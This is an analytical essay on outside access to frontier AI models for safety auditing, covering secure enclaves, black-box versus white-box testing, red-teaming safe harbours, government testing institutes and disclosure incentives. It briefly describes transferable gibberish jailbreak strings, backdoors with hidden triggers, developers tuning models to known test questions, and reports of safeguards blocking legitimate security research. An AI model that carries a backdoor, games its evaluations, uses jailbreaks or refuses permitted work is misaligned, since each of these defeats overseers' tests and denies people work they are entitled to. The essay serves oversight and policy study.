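One of several techniques that allow deep access while limiting leaks is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the auditor an encrypted test. The chip decrypts and runs them where neither side can read the other's material, and releases only the agreed result. It also produces a signed record of the software it ran, which makes it harder for the developer to substitute a different model. Because the developer never sees the test questions, it cannot train the model to pass them.

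An auditor who may request any result from an enclave can request one that reveals the weights, so somebody has to approve the tests and settle disputes about them. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular model achieved a given score while keeping the model secret. That would confirm a published result but would not help an auditor look for problems nobody has reported.

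Auditors can also use simpler methods. An auditor can write her tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or she can work in a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends time limits on access and includes a matrix that matches types of access to their risks. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would.

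### Whether black-box testing is enough

An auditor with black-box access can test a model only through its inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its internal workings. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour and so had an interest in better access, but their examples are good.

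The most striking example is strings of apparent gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training. Researchers computed them from the internals of openly available models, and the same strings then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A person typing ordinary sentences would almost certainly never have found them. But the example also slightly weakens the argument for access to a model's internals, since the researchers succeeded without seeing inside GPT-4 or Claude 2.

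Backdoors are harder for a black-box tester to detect. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger could send prompts for years without finding it. Black-box tests are also easier to game, because a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit because it produces evidence about how the actual system behaves. Black-box access also works on any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Tools for reading a model's internals were immature, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident in 2023 that none could yet support firm conclusions about safety. Deeper access also takes up developers' staff time, because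 somebody has to set up safeguards and supervise visitors.

How much access an audit needs depends largely on what it finds. If a black-box test shows that a model can write ransomware, auditors don't need to look inside the model to confirm it. If the test finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the tester may have missed something, and deeper access helps to tell which. The case for white-box access is therefore strongest when a developer wants to release a powerful model on the grounds that outsiders found no danger in it. Experiments from 2025 cited by Charnock and colleagues support this, since tampering with a model's internals exposed abilities that ordinary prompting had missed entirely.

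Sharing documents and answering evaluators' questions may be the easiest improvement, since this changed some of METR's judgements about Opus 4.6 without requiring access to the model's weights.

### Terms of use and the research safe harbour

Anyone with an account can do black-box research on a public model, but the terms of use may forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies' rules against misuse also banned much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get past safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account for such work or, in principle, sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access.

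The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented its "visual plagiarism problem". Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects too, so some people chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out the researchers the terms deterred most, those who gave up before starting.

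Some developers already promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws, but most of these promises did not cover research into harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two broader commitments:

- A legal safe harbour. The developer would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
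- A technical safe harbour. The developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal when it did, and would restore accounts that it had closed by mistake.

A researcher testing safeguards and a criminal trying to break them may send identical prompts. For lawsuits, the paper proposes judging people afterwards by their conduct, so a criminal who never reports the flaw gets no protection. For accounts, it suggests that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Neither commitment can override criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images for any purpose.

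In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to FAS, an American science policy organisation. OpenAI had already extended its protections to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

### Who decides who gets in

A safe harbour protects people who already have access. Under structured access, the developer still chooses whom to admit and what they may do, and it has a commercial interest in the findings. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped in getting access. Applicants to access programmes often received no reply. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that auditors admitted to a staged release might fear losing early access to the model if they shared unflattering results.

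That paper proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early. Bucknall and Trager suggested a board independent of the company's own research, which would weigh the benefits and dangers of each project. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommended an independently mediated programme. In social media research, the University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

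Panels would remove some of the favouritism, but a developer that takes part voluntarily can still refuse to work with a critical institution or offer an interface too limited to be useful. A legal right of access would deal with both problems. Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers to let outside researchers run a minimum set of tests on a model's internals, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* made a similar suggestion for widely used models. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, so such a law would work best with an independent panel.

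Publishing a model's weights would let researchers examine it without applying for access. Shevlane objected that this gives everyone the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. He thought that people who already had money, data or legal authority would often gain the most. This is a fair point about power in general, but it does not help a researcher whose application has gone unanswered.

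### Research access by 2026

The surveys of 2023 and early 2024 are partly out of date, because some outside evaluators have since been able to read models' written reasoning and some have had more time. Progress is uneven, however. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to models but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information for minor updates to white-box access with comprehensive information for major jumps in ability.

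The safe harbour has become a standard document that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published its terms in January. A company that adopts them agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. Adoption is optional, and the terms cover only the company's own systems. The announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any company that had adopted the terms.

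Universities now receive more offers of access to AI, but mostly to use it as a scientific tool rather than to audit it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open in September 2026, six of them run by AI developers. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven did not report whether people used it. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three. The larger obstacle could come after the award. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research group, asked the university for the approval its policy required, and after 18 days had received only an automated ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it shows that a developer can count access as granted before anyone has permission to use it.

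Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving American models because the safeguards blocked legitimate work. They were switching to open models, some of them Chinese, that they could run themselves and whose use no developer can monitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outside evaluators employee-like access. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot enough that it might not reach a conclusion. Developers also do not always decide who gets access. By July, the US government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

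## Government testing institutes, 2023 to May 2026

In 2023 governments had to ask developers to let them test new models, three years before the White House was choosing who could use them. That May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release, a first for any government. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak said that companies could not be left to "mark their own homework". Before that agreement only the developers could run such tests, and they had a commercial reason to release their models whatever the results.

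### Promises to share

In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the text, which already treats governments and the public differently. The companies would "work toward" sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get past safeguards. They would publish a report on each significant new model, but could leave out any results of dangerous-capability tests that they alone judged irresponsible to publish.

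On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of AI models that might threaten national security or public health to give the US government their safety test results, Roll Call reported in *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The law firm Covington wrote in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order might not affect most AI systems, because a model also had to meet certain technical requirements.

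The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of companies that it believed were building such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ calculations for a model and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at the threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to train a model at the threshold. Companies would have had to report their plans for the next six months, so officials could have heard about a large training run before it started. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

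In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading developers backed government testing of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit chair's statement, said that governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. Those results could have reached much of the world, but the statement did not name a model, a deadline or a type of access. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that nobody knew which models governments would test, or when. Executives at medium-sized technology companies complained that they could not get into the summit.

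The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the clearest written basis for reserving information for governments. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (text in AGORA, 2024). In the seventh commitment, they promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the others, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Under the same commitment, they should still give the withheld detail to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

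A definition at the end of the text says that a company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that meant the United States. Britain had the best-funded testing institute, but for these companies it was at most another trusted actor that they could choose to include. The government of a country with no developer of its own was not the home government of any company. The clause also left open what companies should share and at what stage. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) took up these questions in January 2025.

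### Getting models before release

Sunak had announced in June 2023 that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had not yet agreed with the companies what this meant. They asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused, partly because other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for the same. TIME reports that the officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

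AISI grew out of this effort and opened in November 2023 with £100 million of public money, but it had trouble getting access to unreleased models. Google let it test Gemini Ultra. But in the spring of 2024, people close to the matter told reporters that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting AISI test them first. Anthropic had not yet allowed a pre-release test either. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

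The companies had some reasonable complaints. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, summarising a Financial Times report, describes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The second question had no good answer, because no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in testing.

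Anthropic gave AISI access to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. AISI shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about the launch, Stein-Perlman (2024) suspected that AISI's access had been shallow, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper.

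Two months later the US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They probably helped the UK institute too, because, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

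On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five large American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. The new deals were a surprise because the administration had favoured fast development with few rules. CAISI was also unsettled, as its director, Chris Fall, had recently replaced a former Anthropic employee who reportedly held the job for four days.

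### How an institute tests a model

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about the institute's first year, describes its testing procedure. AISI asks developers for the version of each model they plan to release and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. It also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk to the engineers who know it best. Not every developer has supplied all of this, although NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that companies frequently provide models with weakened or missing safeguards to CAISI, the American centre.

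Release may be only days away when the model arrives, so AISI prepares in advance. It designs the tests, writes down how it will score them and drafts the form of the report before it has access. Testing then proceeds in up to three tiers:

- Automated tests cover many subjects in a few days. Checking and reporting the results brings the total to one or two weeks.
- If those tests suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two on new attack strategies, detailed reading of the model's answers and some testing by specialists.
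- A large jump or a worrying result leads to several weeks of work, which can include experiments comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

AISI called this its ideal and was still working towards it. It is slow compared with the developers' schedules. The week that outside evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is barely enough for the automated tests. AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of the model, but then somebody has to show that the two versions are similar enough.

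Each side also has secrets to protect from the other. If a company could watch AISI's tests on its servers, it could adjust the model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI keeps classified information out of the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, its testers ask for similar help with a harmless one. Inside AISI, each company and test has a code name, and staff see only what their role requires. CAISI's agreements go further and allow testing in classified environments, with specialists from other parts of the government taking part.

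UK AISI gives its findings to the developer before release, and the developer then decides what to do. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said that it was not a regulator, did not certify models as safe and was not responsible for release decisions. It planned to publish only a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and to keep its methods confidential.

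### What reached the public

One test from late 2024 shows how much two institutes could publish when they chose to. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and published their findings on November 19. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes these scores:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
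|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving another AI model (100% is the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. In the first row, the upgraded model solved 13 challenges and its rival 14. The findings about safeguards were more important. The US institute got past the model's safeguards with most of the publicly known jailbreaks it tried, and AISI found that it could get past them routinely. The institutes published these findings even though they reflected badly on Anthropic, but they did so four weeks after the model went on sale and added that other companies' models had the same weakness. On biology, the US institute published its results while AISI withheld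 its own without giving a reason, so the two evidently decided separately what to release.

The following month, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) issued a similar report on OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, but not safeguards.

By September 2025 the companies were describing some of the results themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no findings and referred readers to the two companies' blogs. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online, and OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. AISI, whose access included the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, had found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. These tests clearly made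 the products safer. But a company writing about its own flaws has a strong incentive to focus on the ones it has fixed, and readers could not tell whether there were others.

The institutes kept other results private. TIME learned from anonymous sources that AISI's test of Gemini Ultra had found no significant new risks. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but it did not list the models or give any results. CAISI stopped publishing altogether in June.

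CAISI had been more open about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and published an evaluation of its models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation and had no early access to lose. CAISI's job also included informing the government about international competition in AI. Anyone relying on public reports therefore had a government assessment of a Chinese rival's models but none of many American models that CAISI had tested.

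AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview was much more informative. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

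The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack machinery. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who can log in and keep proper records. These findings and recommendations were useful to security managers who get little help from a system card, and they gave attackers no instructions.

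AISI kept publishing as the models improved. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed all of AISI's attack simulations. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

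### Voluntary access and bad news

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, because a developer that dislikes its report can refuse to supply the next model. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. British officials had already learned from the dispute over model weights to put friendly relations with the companies ahead of pressing their demands. Their government also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. AISI often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them.

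The institutes defend confidentiality as a condition of early access. A developer will not hand over an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to someone who might reveal its secrets. Test questions would also soon become useless if published. A private warning before release can lead the developer to fix a flaw, as happened with ChatGPT Agent, whereas a public warning may help attackers exploit it first.

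This is a convincing case for keeping methods and unfixed flaws secret, but a weaker one for withholding overall scores once a model is on sale. AISI published alarming results on Mythos within a week and kept its access at the time, though it has since lost that access. But Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and AISI's findings supported the company's decision to hold it back. A finding that contradicted a developer's claims just before a big launch would be a better test of AISI's independence. The safeguard results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closest, but they appeared after the launch.

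It is unknown how many unfavorable findings the institutes have withheld. Nobody outside government has an equivalent of the FDA files that Turner and colleagues used to check the published literature on antidepressants. AISI already writes down its plans before each test. Once a model is on sale, AISI could publish a list of the planned tests and mark those whose results it is withholding. This would take little extra work and would show outsiders how many results are missing without revealing the test questions.

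A law requiring developers to supply their models would deal with the dependence itself. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI before it won the 2024 election, but it had not introduced a bill by January 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned against turning AISI into a regulator, arguing that this would damage its standing as a trusted technical body. That is a fair objection to giving AISI the power to punish developers, but it doesn't apply to guaranteeing AISI access to their models. Another agency could enforce the rules, just as the FAA enforces aviation rules while NASA collects safety reports.

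### What developers tell each other

Developers have also built a channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data
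- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons.

A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its tests, strengthen its safeguards or plan for incidents. The restriction protects trade secrets and helps keep the arrangement within competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell each other. The forum reported that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no examples.

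Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments are outside this group, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Models often share weaknesses, as the gibberish jailbreaks showed, so a jailbreak that one member reports to the others may well work on a model whose developer never hears of it. The forum planned to admit more companies and was exploring how to share information with governments. In May 2026, governments, independent researchers and the public were still outside the arrangement.

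The forum also argued that sharing information through such a channel should not trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. It wanted to reserve formal reports for serious incidents and use voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. The history of aviation reporting suggests the forum is right about the incentive. But NASA passed on the hazards pilots reported and published many of the reports. Under the forum's arrangement, six competitors could know about a dangerous weakness without any government knowing about it.

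## What the public can read and what subscribers can buy, 2023 to 2026

Most people don't belong to a government testing institute or a developers' forum, so what they know about AI risk depends on what developers choose to publish. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that many products can build on.) The average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed so much between editions that these averages are a poor guide to whether transparency rose or fell.

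### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a particular fact, and a company gets one point for making it public. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company reports incidents.

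The team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company puts into answering.

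A company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not reflect how dangerous its models are. IBM got the highest score ever, 95, but its Granite models are far from the frontier, and IBM put the total cost of one of them at about $10 million. Only 15 of the 100 indicators are listed under risks or measures to reduce them. A company earns as many points for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing a risk evaluation.

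### Comparing the three editions

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the reports | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for six others |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Scores in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index ran from 12 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from letting companies write their own reports, in which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public learned from these reports, but the companies released the information because the researchers asked for it.

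The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from an average of about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the difference came from a change in who was scored, since the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Harder questions may explain some of the remaining drop. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, so they became slightly more open over the whole period, if the two sets of questions are comparable at all.

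Some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 on questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named no supplier in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

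Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in the 2026 edition because new EU rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The project's website lists no 2026 edition, so the prediction remains untested.

### What companies publish about risk

Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since good capability scores attract customers and admitting a risk could lead to lawsuits.

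The researchers score only one flagship model per company, so even the four companies that did well on this question may not do so for every model. OpenAI was scored on o3, but Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that it also released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it had done any safety testing. Google may not have broken the companies' 2023 promise to the White House to publish such reports, since the promise set no deadline, but a late report is little use to someone deciding on release day whether to adopt the model.

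*Silent Updates* (2026) scores what companies disclose about their models after release. It warns that a low score means public evidence is missing and does not show that the company behaved badly. This warning applies to all such scorecards.

### What developers promise to disclose

Several developers have published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, scores twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Overall scores are low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Promises to inform the public tend to score higher. Scores for promises to share information with governments and other companies vary widely, and seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

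| Company | Promises to disclose risks to the public | Promises to share with governments and other companies | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 90% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 35 |
| Amazon | 50% | 75% | 39 |
| Google (Google DeepMind for promises) | 25% | 50% | 41 |

Companies' promises are a weak guide to their practice. OpenAI scored 10% because its framework mentions working with governments without specifying what it would share, yet it has given unreleased models to both the British and the American institutes. xAI's framework scored 75% for public disclosure, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the company tied for last place in the transparency index and got no points under the heading of risks. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, which revised its framework after releasing the model that the index covers. But the revision also weakened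 some promises. In February 2025 xAI had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and by August it said only that it "may" do so.

Developers make their firmest promises to their own governments. Anthropic said it would notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised more detailed information to the UAE government. These promises follow the pattern of the Seoul commitments and offer nothing to countries without a developer. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

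### What the largest companies say about AI risk

Banks, retailers and manufacturers also create risks when they use AI, and they publish even less about them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They looked for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, whether or not the company described its response. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimated the share among the largest 1,000 at 62%, plus or minus about eight points.

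Companies most often mentioned the risks of discrimination (41% of the 100 largest) and of weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Experts generally worried more about other risks. In a separate survey of 272 specialists, the most severe expected harms included an unsafe race between developers and the concentration of power in those who control AI. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either. The pattern also holds for companies that build general-purpose models, which have more reason than a supermarket to warn shareholders about an AI race. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

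The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic, at least, publishes a good deal about misalignment, so the figures represent established technology companies better than the specialist labs. A company may also manage a risk well without mentioning it. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

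Saeri and colleagues think companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may even attract criticism. Economists once had a strong argument for expecting otherwise.

### Why silence should unravel

If buyers assume the worst about companies that disclose nothing, almost every company should want to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces this argument, known as unraveling, to 1981 work by the economists Grossman and Milgrom.

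Suppose ten AI firms have safety scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders cannot see a silent firm's score, so they assume it equals the average for all silent firms. A firm discloses its score if it is higher than that average.

| Round | Scores of silent firms | Average credited to them | Firms that now disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
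| 1 | 10 to 100 | 55 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 |
| 2 | 10 to 50 | 30 | 40, 50 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | None |

At first no firm discloses its score, and outsiders assume each has the average, 55. This underrates the top five firms, including the one with 60, so they have a reason to disclose. Once they do, the average for the rest falls to 30, and the firms with 40 and 50 have a reason to follow. This continues, without any law requiring it, until only the worst firm is silent, and outsiders can work out that it has the one remaining score.

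Now suppose disclosing hurts a firm as much as losing 18 points would, perhaps through staff time, legal risk or secrets given away. A firm then discloses only if its score is more than 18 points above the average of the firms that don't disclose.

| Round | Scores of silent firms | Average credited to them | Score needed to disclose | Firms that now disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 55 | Above 73 | 80, 90, 100 |
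| 2 | 10 to 70 | 40 | Above 58 | 60, 70 |
| 3 | 10 to 50 | 30 | Above 48 | 50 |
| 4 | 10 to 40 | 25 | Above 43 | None |

The process stops with four firms silent. The firm with 40 stays silent because disclosing its score would leave it with 22 after costs, less than the 25 it gets for saying nothing. Its silence helps the firm with 10, which also gets 25, 15 points more than it deserves. Outsiders know that all four are below average, but they cannot tell the mediocre firm from the dangerous one. Halving the cost to 9 would leave only two firms silent, which is an argument for standard forms and protection from lawsuits as well as for mandatory disclosure.

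### Why it does not happen in AI

Disclosure costs are only one of the things that can stop the unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why sellers in many markets fail to disclose voluntarily, and several features of AI make the problem worse.

The biggest problem is that a developer usually cannot prove its score. A system card is mainly the company's account of its own tests, which outsiders can seldom repeat. If a firm that scored 10 can claim 80 and nobody can check, a sensible reader will also discount an honest firm's 80, and firms will have much less to gain from honesty. Independent testing would help more than longer system cards would.

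Many readers also fail to notice when information is missing, or to draw the right conclusion from its absence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players receiving the disclosures were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Few chatbot users get such feedback about the chatbot's safety report. To notice an omission, they would have to know that the report should exist and which tests it should include.

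The transparency index offers some indirect support for this explanation. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that also serve consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the risks of a model they build into their products. But the group of four is small, and IBM alone raises its average by 9 points.

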